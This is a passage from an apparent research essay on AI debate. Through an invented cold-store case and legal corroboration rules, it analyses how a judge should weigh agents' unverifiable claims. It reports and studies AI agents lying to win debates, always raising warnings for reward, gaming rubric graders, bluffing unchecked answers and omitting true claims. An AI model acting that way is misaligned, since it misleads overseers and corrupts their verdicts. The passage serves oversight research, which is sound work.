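| Every agent is honest | 324 | 18 |
| Half are dishonest, independently | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Half are dishonest, and the two always match | 1.8 | 1.8 |

If every agent is honest, the main danger is misleading evidence, such as a reading from a faulty probe, so a second probe is extremely valuable. If half the agents lie, a second probe adds almost nothing for the judge, but a second agent whose honesty is independent of the first's helps a lot.

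Two copies of one model reading two different sensors belong near the bottom of the table. If training has taught the model to report a warning whatever happens, both copies will do so. They may also make the same mistakes, such as mistaking glare on the ice for meltwater. Using models from different companies should help, though they may have learnt similar habits from similar training data.

Shared evidence is easy to miss when it passes through several systems. One thermometer may trigger both a camera alert and an email alarm, which then look like two sources. An agent that coordinates others can cause the same confusion by repeating what a subagent told it. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. A judge who heard such a claim from both the coordinator and the subagent would count it twice.

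A debater that chooses which sources to show can weaken the rule without lying. Suppose the shipment contains ten tamper-proof probes like the one above, with independent errors. Warm readings from two probes that the judge picked at random have a ratio of 324. But if the agent reads all ten and shows the judge two warm readings, the ratio is only about 12, because a sound shipment produces at least two warm readings 8.6% of the time. The second debater can correct this if it has access to the other eight readings. If it doesn't, the judge should pick the probes or make the agent name them before reading them.

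### A panel of identical models

Running several copies of a model and letting them discuss the evidence is a popular way to check a judgment. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested a panel of three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, which had to decide whether a claim followed from a supplied text. Ji instructed one copy to be sceptical, another to defend the claim, and the third to check it as an expert in the subject. Each gave a verdict, read the others' arguments and gave a final verdict. A fixed rule then combined the final verdicts, normally by majority vote.

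Ji compared the panel with a single GPT-5 mini on 1,950 examples from six sets of test questions. The panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 percentage points higher on one set to 4.4 points lower on another. It was reliably better on two sets and reliably worse on one, and the other three results were inconclusive. One of the two gains was from 48.5% to 50.5%, on questions where guessing would score 50%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of debate, because the panel and the single judge were different models. When Ji replaced GPT-5 mini with a reasoning model on the set where the panel had gained 8.5 points, the panel scored 1.3 points lower than the reasoning model.

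The panel's second-round arguments typically added little to what the copies had written in the first round. Verdicts given with at least 90% confidence were right only about 58% of the time. The defender and the expert tended to be wrong on the same examples, with a correlation of 0.86 across all six sets (0 would mean no connection and 1 would mean that they always erred together). The sceptic's errors were less correlated with the defender's, at 0.52, but the other two could outvote it. Ji also tried seven rewrites of the instructions, and 49 of 120 test examples remained wrong under the original and all seven rewrites.

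These copies were judging texts, not reporting events, and their errors weren't lies, but the correlations still give a rough idea of how much evidence a second copy might add. If half of all agents are dishonest and the honesty of the two cold-store agents has a correlation of 0.86, their matching reports have a ratio of 1.9. With a correlation of 0.52, the ratio is 2.3. So giving copies different roles may make them somewhat more independent, but less so than a separate source would be. Ji suggests using different models and giving them different evidence, but did not test either.

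Discussion among the copies helped on one set, where copies that could see the full earlier discussion were right 83.6% of the time, compared with 78.8% when Ji hid it. That is a reason for a panel of judges to share arguments. But a witness that has read another agent's account may repeat it, so the judge should get the second agent's report before that agent learns what the first one said.

### What the rule costs an honest debater

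A two-source rule blocks a true claim whenever no second source exists. Suppose every agent is honest, a second source exists on 60% of nights, and each source detects spoilage 90% of the time. If the food has spoilt, a warning meets the rule only 49% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9), compared with 90% if the agent's word alone were enough. Nights with no second source account for 36 of the 41 percentage points lost, so better sensors would help less than having a second source on more nights.

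| Rule | Average loss if every agent is honest | Average loss if half are dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Act on one agent's word | $3,800 | $19,900 |
| Require two sources, when a second always exists | $3,890 | $11,870 |
| Require two sources, when a second exists on 60% of nights | $10,330 | $15,120 |
| Give the agent's word no credit | $20,000 | $20,000 |

When a second source always exists, the rule costs honest agents almost nothing. When it exists on only 60% of nights, the rule costs $6,530 a night if every agent is honest and saves $4,780 if half are dishonest.

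The judge could waive the rule on nights when there was no second source. If every agent is honest, that would cut the loss from $10,330 to about $3,850. But the judge would have to confirm for itself that no other source existed, since a dishonest agent could falsely claim there was none.

Requiring the sources to agree can also be too strict when a second source exists. If both agents are certain to be honest, and one reports a warning while the other reports none, the combined ratio is 1.9, which is just enough to justify destroying the food. If one agent in ten is dishonest, the ratio falls to about 0.7, and the judge should sell the food.

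Requiring a second source greatly reduces the reward for lying but doesn't remove it. When one agent's word is enough, an agent that reports a warning every night wins every night, and an honest agent wins on 13.5% of nights. If the judge also requires a warning from an honest second source, the liar wins on 13.5% of nights and the honest agent on 8.3%. The requirement works only if the second source gains nothing when the first one wins. If training rewards both agents for the same verdict, both will learn to report a warning every night.

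### Corroboration in Scottish criminal trials

Scottish courts generally cannot convict anyone on the testimony of a single witness. Corroboration can come from another eyewitness or from circumstances described by other people. In *His Majesty's Advocate against CLB* (2023), the High Court of Justiciary traces the requirement to biblical, Roman and church law, and notes that it mattered most when the penalty was death. After the church abolished trial by ordeal in 1215, courts across mainland Europe came to require either a confession or at least two witnesses, partly because people trusted human judges less than they had trusted God.

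Scottish judges have loosened the requirement in three rulings on sexual offences since 2023. The Judiciary of Scotland's *Lord Advocate's Reference No. 1 of 2023* (2023) explains that, under a 1997 decision, evidence from someone who saw the complainer (the alleged victim) in distress soon after the alleged offence could corroborate that the complainer hadn't consented, but not the complainer's account of what had happened. Seven judges overruled that decision, so such evidence can now corroborate the account too.

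Carloway (2024) gave the leading opinion in the next ruling, *His Majesty’s Advocate against PG and JM*, which nine judges decided. The opinion holds that what a complainer told someone soon after the event can corroborate the complainer's later testimony, both that the crime happened and who committed it. Lady Dorrian agreed, reasoning that the person who heard the statement gives independent evidence. Lady Paton dissented on using such statements to corroborate who committed the crime, because only the complainer had seen the attacker, however many people heard the attacker named. She also cited the manual for Scottish judges, which warns against treating two witnesses who heard the same confession as two sources.

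Lady Paton gave the example of a petrol station worker who mistakes a local man for a robber. In *Corroboration case is Lord Carloway's magnum opus*, Barclay objects that the worker is also the only source for the robbery itself. He thinks an early statement must be able to corroborate either all of the account or none of it.

An early statement guards against invention but not against honest mistakes. Suppose the cold-store agent had messaged a technician at 2.15 a.m., before anyone proposed a debate, to say that the manager had found the door open. Half of all agents are dishonest, but only one in five of those would have planted the story so early, and an honest agent always sends the message after a warning. The claim and the message together then have a ratio of 4.4, which raises the chance of spoilage to 33%. But the message does not help if the agent misheard the manager, because it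 repeats the mistake. Lady Paton likewise accepted that speaking soon after the event reduces the risk of invention, but said that the risk of an honest misidentification remains.

The third ruling, the High Court of Justiciary's *His Majesty's Advocate against PK* (2026), concerned a man who said that sex with his former partner had always been consensual. Forensic scientists had found his sperm on swabs from her, which showed that sex had taken place but was equally consistent with her consent. The prosecution asked whether this evidence could corroborate her account of rape. According to Dunlop's *The death of corroboration*, the court held that it could. Dunlop, who leads Scotland's advocates and represented the accused in the 2023 case, argues that corroboration is now an empty formality in prosecutions for sexual offences.

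Under Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely on either side's account has a likelihood ratio of 1, however well it fits one of them. Whether it is equally likely depends on what the other side disputes. The accused man in the 2023 case had told the police that there was no sexual contact, and similar forensic evidence would have been powerful against that denial. In the cold store, a record of the 2 a.m. call would be strong evidence against a second debater who said the manager never rang. It would prove nothing about the food if the second debater accepted that the call took place and the manager rang at that time every night.

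The old requirement seriously harmed people who were telling the truth. Rape Crisis Scotland points out that survivors often delay reporting until it may be too late to gather forensic evidence, and that such cases were far less likely to reach court in Scotland than in England. The Herald reported that the 2023 ruling could bring hundreds of unprosecuted cases to court. Carloway argues that the main protection against wrongful conviction is the need to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, not the number of sources. A judge in an AI debate can similarly ask how much each source changes the odds that a claim is true, instead of requiring two sources.

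### Two witnesses to treason

The United States Constitution has a stricter rule for treason. A conviction requires two witnesses to the same overt act, unless the accused confesses in open court. At the Constitutional Convention, Benjamin Franklin supported the requirement because he thought perjury was too easy to use against innocent people in such cases.

*Cramer v. United States* (1945) closely parallels the phone call. FBI agents had watched Anthony Cramer meet German saboteurs and talk with them over drinks in New York, but could not tell the court what the men had said. The Supreme Court overturned Cramer's treason conviction because the meetings the agents had seen did not in themselves show that he had helped the saboteurs. Likewise, two people who saw the cold-store agent on the phone at 2.10 a.m. would establish that there was a call, but not that the manager mentioned the door.

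England's Treason Act of 1695 also required two witnesses, but each could testify to a different act of the same treason. The English rule would accept one agent that heard the call and another that saw the frost, while the American rule would require two agents that both saw the frost. If agents are mostly honest, observations of different events are much stronger evidence. But if many of them lie, the difference nearly disappears, and two witnesses to the same event have an advantage because the second debater can question them separately about the same details and compare their answers.

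### Evidence the agent could have kept

The cold-store agent has no second source partly because it didn't copy the temperature log before the system overwrote it.

When a party destroys a record, a court may draw an adverse inference, concluding that the record would have hurt that party's case. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to have it valued. The apprentice removed the stones and gave back the empty socket. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, they should assume it was of the finest quality that would fit and set the damages accordingly.

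Modern courts are more cautious. Under the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information once it can expect a lawsuit. If it fails to do so and the information is lost and can't be replaced, the court may act to repair the harm to the other side. It may presume that the information was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it. The committee that drafted this rule reasoned that information lost through carelessness could have helped either side.

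How much a missing log should count against the agent depends on how often logs go missing for innocent reasons. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the food is spoilt, before taking the missing log into account. The log would read warm 90% of the time if the food is spoilt and 5% of the time if it is sound, and an agent arguing for destruction always hides a cold reading. If 50% of logs go missing for innocent reasons, a missing log lowers the chance of spoilage to 5.9%. If only 5% do, it lowers the chance to 1.7%. If 90% do, it lowers the chance only to 9.2%.

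The inference is fair when the agent controlled the log, knew it was about to disappear, had reason to expect a dispute and could easily have saved it. An agent about to propose destroying $40,000 of food has good reason to expect one. Courts usually hold a company responsible for its own computer systems, but an agent may have had no say in how long its employer's system keeps logs.

Courts also use adverse inferences to punish and deter. In a lawsuit, the party that destroyed the record bears the loss. If the cold-store judge punishes the agent by selling the food, the customers may bear the loss instead. The judge should therefore deduct points from the agent for failing to save the log, and use the remaining evidence to decide what to do with the food.

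### Announcing the rule in advance

The rule gives an agent a reason to save its log only if the agent learns about the rule before the log is gone. Suppose nobody can fake a log, and the judge announces that a saved log will get credit but the agent's word about the temperature will not. Before the announcement, half of all logs disappear innocently. Afterwards, agents take more care, and only one in twenty disappears that way.

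| | Half of logs lost | One in twenty lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that spoilt food has a saved log showing warmth | 45% | 85.5% |
| Judge's average loss a night | $11,900 | $4,610 |

The announcement saves $7,290 a night. The result is the same however many agents are dishonest, because a dishonest agent can hide a cold log but can't produce a warm one that doesn't exist.

The rule has to specify what to save. If the agent can take ten readings and keep the warmest, its saved reading is much weaker evidence, just as when it chose among ten probes. Ideally, the surrounding software should save every reading automatically. The recording also has to cover any agents that help with the work. Some of the tools that Smyth and colleagues tested stored subagents' activity separately, so the researchers had to collect those records to tell which files an agent and its subagents had read. Digital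 signatures and tamper-evident logs can show whether anyone has altered a record since its creation, but not whether it was accurate when created.

Storage is rarely a serious problem in a place like the cold store. A camera that saves a one-megabyte picture every minute produces about 43 gigabytes a month, and a temperature log needs far less space. A complete copy of the machine state in Buhl and colleagues' hypothetical datacentre could be enormous, so developers might save only the parts relevant to an agent's decisions, such as the output of any experiment it chose to drop.

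Privacy is harder to protect. The camera may film people at work, and a call about the door may also cover a manager's health problems or complaints about a colleague. European data-protection law bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. The cold store could let nobody open the recordings unless someone raises a dispute, and delete them after a month if nobody does. It could also avoid recording the call by using a written summary that the manager confirms.

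Recording can also discourage people from speaking. Suppose the cold store records every call, every agent is honest, and the judge acts on each recorded warning. If managers who dislike being recorded give a quarter fewer warnings, the judge loses another $4,050 a night on average, mostly because more spoilt food reaches customers.

Getting confirmation also takes time. If the door is still open, the agent should close it before asking the manager for a text, and a judge who penalised it for acting first would be encouraging it to let food spoil. Some nights the manager won't reply before the lorry has to leave, and the judge can excuse an agent that asked promptly. The agent's unanswered text is still some evidence, because it shows that the agent was giving the same account of the call before the debate began.

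## Choosing among the rules and what honest debaters learn from them

If the manager never answers the agent's text, the judge has only the agent's word and must choose a rule. The table shows each of the four rules applied on its own. A true warning is one the manager gave, though the food has spoilt in only two thirds of those cases. An invented warning is one the agent made up.

| Rule | After a true warning | After an invented warning | Error that remains |
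|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting: give the call no credit | Sells | Sells | Sells spoilt food when the call is the only evidence |
| Presumption: require a 90% chance of spoilage | Sells | Sells | The same, and also sells when checked evidence puts the chance at 69% |
| Cross-examination: act if the story survives questioning | Destroys nine times in ten | Destroys half the time | Believes well-prepared liars and disbelieves honest agents that stumble |
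| Second source: act only if another source agrees | Destroys if a second source exists and agrees | Sells, unless the second source also reports a warning | Sells spoilt food when there is no second source |

The cross-examination row assumes that questioning exposes half the liars, which is optimistic. For the last rule, suppose a second source exists on 60% of nights and is another agent, as likely to be dishonest as the first. The judge's average losses per night are then:

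| Rule | Every agent honest | Half dishonest | Every agent dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the agent's word | $3,800 | $19,900 | $36,000 |
| Discounting, or a 90% presumption | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Cross-examination | $5,420 | $16,700 | $28,000 |
| Second source | $10,330 | $15,120 | $29,600 |

Discounting does better than cross-examination only if more than about 65% of agents are dishonest, and better than requiring a second source only if more than about 71% are. But if the verdict is the training reward, the share of dishonest agents may well rise that high, because cross-examination and requiring a second source both still favour an agent that always reports a warning. The judge should therefore choose a rule that suits the agents training will produce.

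### Three tests for choosing a rule

The judge should first ask whether anyone could undo the action, and whether anyone could undo a refusal. If only the action is reversible, the judge can accept the agent's word for now and check later. If only the refusal is reversible, a presumption against the action does little harm. In the cold store example, nobody can restore burned food or take back food that customers have eaten, so the judge has to weigh the harm each mistake would do.

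A single mistake also matters less when the habit behind it can be corrected soon. Buhl and colleagues argue that debate training works best in a low-stakes setting, where the largest possible loss from a single decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before developers retrain the system, is small compared with everything at stake. If the cold store retrained its agent after every 30 shipments, it could lose up to $6 million (30 × $200,000) before training corrected a bad habit.

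The next question is whether delay is cheap. Selling and destroying lose the same amount, about $33,000 on average, when the chance of spoilage is 1/6. The choice between them is most in doubt at that point, so a delay that costs more than about $33,000 is never worthwhile. The laboratory test costs only $5,000. A judge who orders it after every warning loses between $2,675 and $5,000 a night, which is less than under any rule in the table, however many agents lie.

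If delay would do too much harm, the judge should ask whether a second source could have existed. If the agent could easily have got one and knew the judge would ask for it, the judge should require it. If no second source was possible, requiring one only blocks true claims. The judge should then question the agent, decide how much weight to give its claim based on the share of agents likely to be lying, and compare the result with the threshold set by the harm that wrong verdicts would do. If the verdicts also train the agent and nothing else keeps it honest, the judge should give the claim no weight.

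### A payment and a shutdown

Two more invented cases show how the tests can lead to opposite decisions on equally thin evidence.

An accounts agent proposes to pay a supplier's $50,000 invoice into a new bank account. It says the supplier's finance director rang to change the details, but nobody recorded the call. The company can't get the money back if it goes to the wrong account, while paying late costs only $200. Paying now makes sense only if the chance that the account is wrong is below 0.4% ($200 / $50,000).

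Even if the judge trusts the agent completely, the new details could be wrong, because a fraudster could have made the call. The judge should refuse the payment until someone confirms the details by phoning the supplier on the number already on file. This rule does little harm to an honest agent, since the payment goes through a day late at worst.

In the other case, an agent wants to shut down a chemical reactor. It says a gauge briefly showed dangerously high pressure, but the gauge doesn't store its readings and now reads normal. A shutdown costs $30,000, and the operators can restart the reactor the next day. If there is a fault and the reactor keeps running, it will explode, at a cost of $10 million. The judge should order the shutdown if the chance of a fault is above 0.3% ($30,000 / $10 million).

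Suppose this chance was 0.1% before the agent spoke, and honest agents are as reliable as in the cold store, reporting high pressure 90% of the time when there is a fault and 5% of the time when there isn't. The judge should then act on the agent's word unless more than about 27% of agents would report high pressure whatever the gauge showed. The judge shouldn't wait for a second source, because the reactor might explode first. The damage estimate should come from the plant's engineers, since a dishonest agent could win by exaggerating it.

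Inspectors can look for the fault after the shutdown, so the judge can reward honest warnings. The score should reflect the costs, with $30,000 deducted for each shutdown and $10 million added when it prevents an explosion. Counting right and wrong alarms equally would punish honest agents, because less than 2% of their alarms would be right. Under the cost-based score, an honest alarm gains about $147,000 on average, while an agent that always asks for a shutdown loses an average of $20,000 each time.

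### How much to reward proof

Training on a judge's verdicts can change what agents report even when they know the truth. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small language models to classify short programs as correct or buggy. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input that made the program fail, which a checker could confirm. Or it could answer "correct", which was always rewarded without a check, even when the model was bluffing about a buggy program.

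Let *b* be the reward for the unchecked answer, *r* the reward for an input that exposes a bug, and *p* the chance that the model's input works. To a first approximation, training should preserve honesty if *p* × *r* is greater than *b*. One model's inputs worked 73.5% of the time, so for that model *r* had to be at least 1.36 times *b*. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction on programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics. In every run where *p* × *r* exceeded *b*, the final model still gave the honest kind of answer more than 20% of the time. When *p* × *r* was well below *b*, honesty usually collapsed.

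Too large a reward for proof also did harm. When *p* × *r* was three times *b*, the share of correct programs that the models called correct fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other. The models gained nothing by calling fewer of them correct, because no input can expose a bug in a correct program. Training on buggy programs had changed how they judged correct ones. When *p* × *r* was only twice *b*, both models ended training about as accurate on correct programs as before. Each model had only one run at each level, so the exact limits are uncertain.

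A cold-store agent could develop a similar bias. It can sometimes prove that food has spoilt, for example with a picture of melted ice, but it can rarely prove that nothing went wrong all night. If the judge rewards proof far more than an honest report that the food seems fine, the agent may start reporting faults in sound shipments. This is an inference from the program experiment, and nobody has tested it on agents' accounts of events.

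Bottman and Oblomkov also found a way to reduce the reward for proof later. On one set of logic puzzles, they first trained a model with a reward given only for proof, then switched to one also given for bluffs. The model stayed at least 67% honest. When they used the second reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15%, then recovered to at most 47%. A developer might similarly start with a large reward for saved records and reduce it only once agents are good at keeping them.

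### True facts that nobody can prove

A judge who gives unverifiable claims no credit may teach honest debaters to stop mentioning them. In a debate with a word limit, a sentence about the phone call earns no credit and takes space from evidence that might win. An agent that leaves it out isn't lying, but the judge never learns there was a call to look up in the phone records. Scoring the verdict doesn't prevent this because, as Holland and colleagues point out, debaters can often reach the same correct verdict with different selections of true claims.

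No experiment appears to have measured this kind of omission in debate. The closest evidence comes from training models to give factually accurate answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that a model rewarded for factual accuracy can raise its score by giving less detail.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) saw a small effect of this sort in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, when they retrained models with five published methods. With one method, the share of claims in biographies supported by evidence rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, but the number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.1 to 10.9. That run used only a tenth of the original training, and the method's developers had reported gains on both measures. Another method, built for short questions, produced one-word answers even when the question called for a long answer.

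A poor checker can make a model withhold even more. In *TruthRL* (2025), a model trained with a simple rule-based checker declined to answer the vast majority of questions. Using a language model as the checker instead avoided this. An honest debater whose true claims keep failing the judge's test could also learn to withhold them. But these experiments concerned public facts, so they don't show how often an agent would leave out something only it had witnessed.

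Some knowledge is hard to prove even when every record survives. Buhl and colleagues note that an AI system may know some truths only through rules of thumb learnt from many examples. An agent that has handled thousands of shipments might recognise a bad one without being able to give an argument the judge could follow.

One remedy would be to let each debater keep a separate list of facts it believes but can't prove. The list wouldn't count toward the word limit or affect the debater's reward. The judge should not see it, since people and AI models both have trouble ignoring what they have read. Someone else could use the list to look for surviving records and pass on to the judge only what they find.

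### Better actions with weaker evidence

An agent may also choose a worse action because it can prove its reasons for choosing that action. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2018) prove in *Disclosure and Choice* that this can happen when an agent cares about both a project's outcome and what an observer believes before the outcome is known.

Suppose one project is certain to be worth 10 but never produces evidence. Another is worth 12 or 0, with equal probability, and always produces evidence that the agent can show or hide. The agent's payoff is half the project's true value plus half the value the observer believes it has. If the observer expects the second project, it takes silence to mean a value of 0. The agent would then earn 5 from the first project and an average of 6 from the second. The observer's expectation can therefore lead the agent to choose the second project, even though the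 first is worth 4 more on average.

In the cold store, an agent trained under a second-source rule might make a similar choice and move warm food to a distant store that has a temperature logger, even if a nearer store without one would save more of it. The agent would not have to lie to do this, and a judge who saw only the log might approve.

Such choices can have causes other than a lack of proof. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker about several projects and can recommend only one. Both want the best project, but the adviser ignores the value the decision-maker would get from rejecting them all. When that value is moderate, the adviser leans towards projects that look better, even if both would prefer another. A presumption against acting could have a similar effect, since it makes the agent's proposal compete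 with the default.

Training an AI system to give checkable answers can reduce its accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained an old, small model on school mathematics. It reached 57.0% accuracy when they rewarded only correct answers, but 22.3% when they trained it both to solve problems and to convince a checker. Kim and Lee caution that the second figure may be lower partly because that version did not reason before writing its proof.

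They avoided the loss by dividing the work. One model solved the problem, and a second rewrote the solution to make it easier to check, with a penalty for changing the answer. Accuracy was then 56.9%. A cold store could train one model to choose actions by their results and another to present the reasons. The first model would then be less likely to favour actions that are easy to defend, provided it wasn't also trained on the judge's verdicts. But the second model still couldn't produce a recording of the manager's call.

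### Evidence that only looks checkable

If the judge rewards checkable evidence without checking it, an honest agent may learn to overstate how checkable its evidence is. Suppose the judge wants a record showing that the manager called and mentioned the door. The agent offers a phone record that shows only the call, and describes it as confirming the warning. That description is false, even though the manager did call and give the warning.

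Graders do reward evidence that meets only part of a requirement. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions. An AI grader scored each answer against a list of criteria, and three stronger AI models later reviewed the grader's decisions. As training with a weak grader went on, the model gained credit for criteria it had not previously met. In medicine, the share of this new credit that all three reviewers rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

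Across both graders and both subjects, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion in 36% of the mistakes, and credited something the answer never stated in another 35%. The experiment did not test whether agents misdescribe records, but a judge in the cold-store case could make both mistakes with the phone record.

The judge should therefore give no credit for a record until someone has checked it against the claim. Cross-examination may also teach honest agents to overstate, by giving an exact time when they are unsure because admitting doubt looks evasive.

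### One rule for both debaters

The same standard of evidence should apply to both debaters. If the judge discounted only the agent's unrecorded calls, the second debater could invent a call about a faulty incinerator and win. But the same rule can affect the debaters differently when only one of them was present. Refusing credit for the manager's call hurts the agent but not the second debater, who had no such call to report.

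The European Court of Human Rights faced a related problem in its 1993 judgment in *Dombo Beheer B.V. v. The Netherlands*. A company said its bank had agreed orally to extend its credit. Only two people had attended the meeting, one from each side. Dutch law did not let parties testify in their own cases, and the courts treated the company's former managing director as the company itself, so they refused to hear him but heard the bank's branch manager. The rule was the same for both sides, but it excluded only one of the two witnesses. The Court held that this put the company at a substantial disadvantage and denied it a fair hearing.

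Hearing both men would have restored the balance, but sometimes only one witness is available. Many American states long barred people with claims against a dead person's estate from testifying about their dealings with that person, because the dead person could not testify in reply. This rule protected estates from invented claims but also defeated honest claimants, much as discounting does. *Evidence-Witnesses-Deadman Statutes-Corroboration* describes a compromise in New Mexico and three other jurisdictions, where survivors could testify but could not win without corroboration.

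The best reply to the objection is to keep one rule for both debaters and give them equal access to the evidence. The cold store could let the second debater listen to the agent's calls and watch its camera, and let both debaters record what they hear and see. The second debater could then expose an invented warning. Access without a recording would help less, because a debater trained to win, like the critic in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, may refuse to concede a real warning.

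A model by Ben-Porath and colleagues gives some theoretical support for equal access. In one version, a challenger who wants the observer to think badly of the project may also have evidence. The agent takes too many risks if it is more likely than the challenger to have evidence, and too few if it is less likely. It chooses the best project only when both are equally likely to have evidence.

Equal access requires planning, so it can't help a judge who learns about the call afterwards. Believing the agent because it was the only witness would then be unfair to the second debater, who can't rebut claims about a call it never heard. If the agent couldn't have made a record, the judge may still have to rule against the agent and sell the food, but the developers should leave that loss out of the agent's training reward.

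Swapping the two models' sides between debates would not solve the problem. Each would win about half the time, but both would still learn that a true account earns no reward when no one else can check it.
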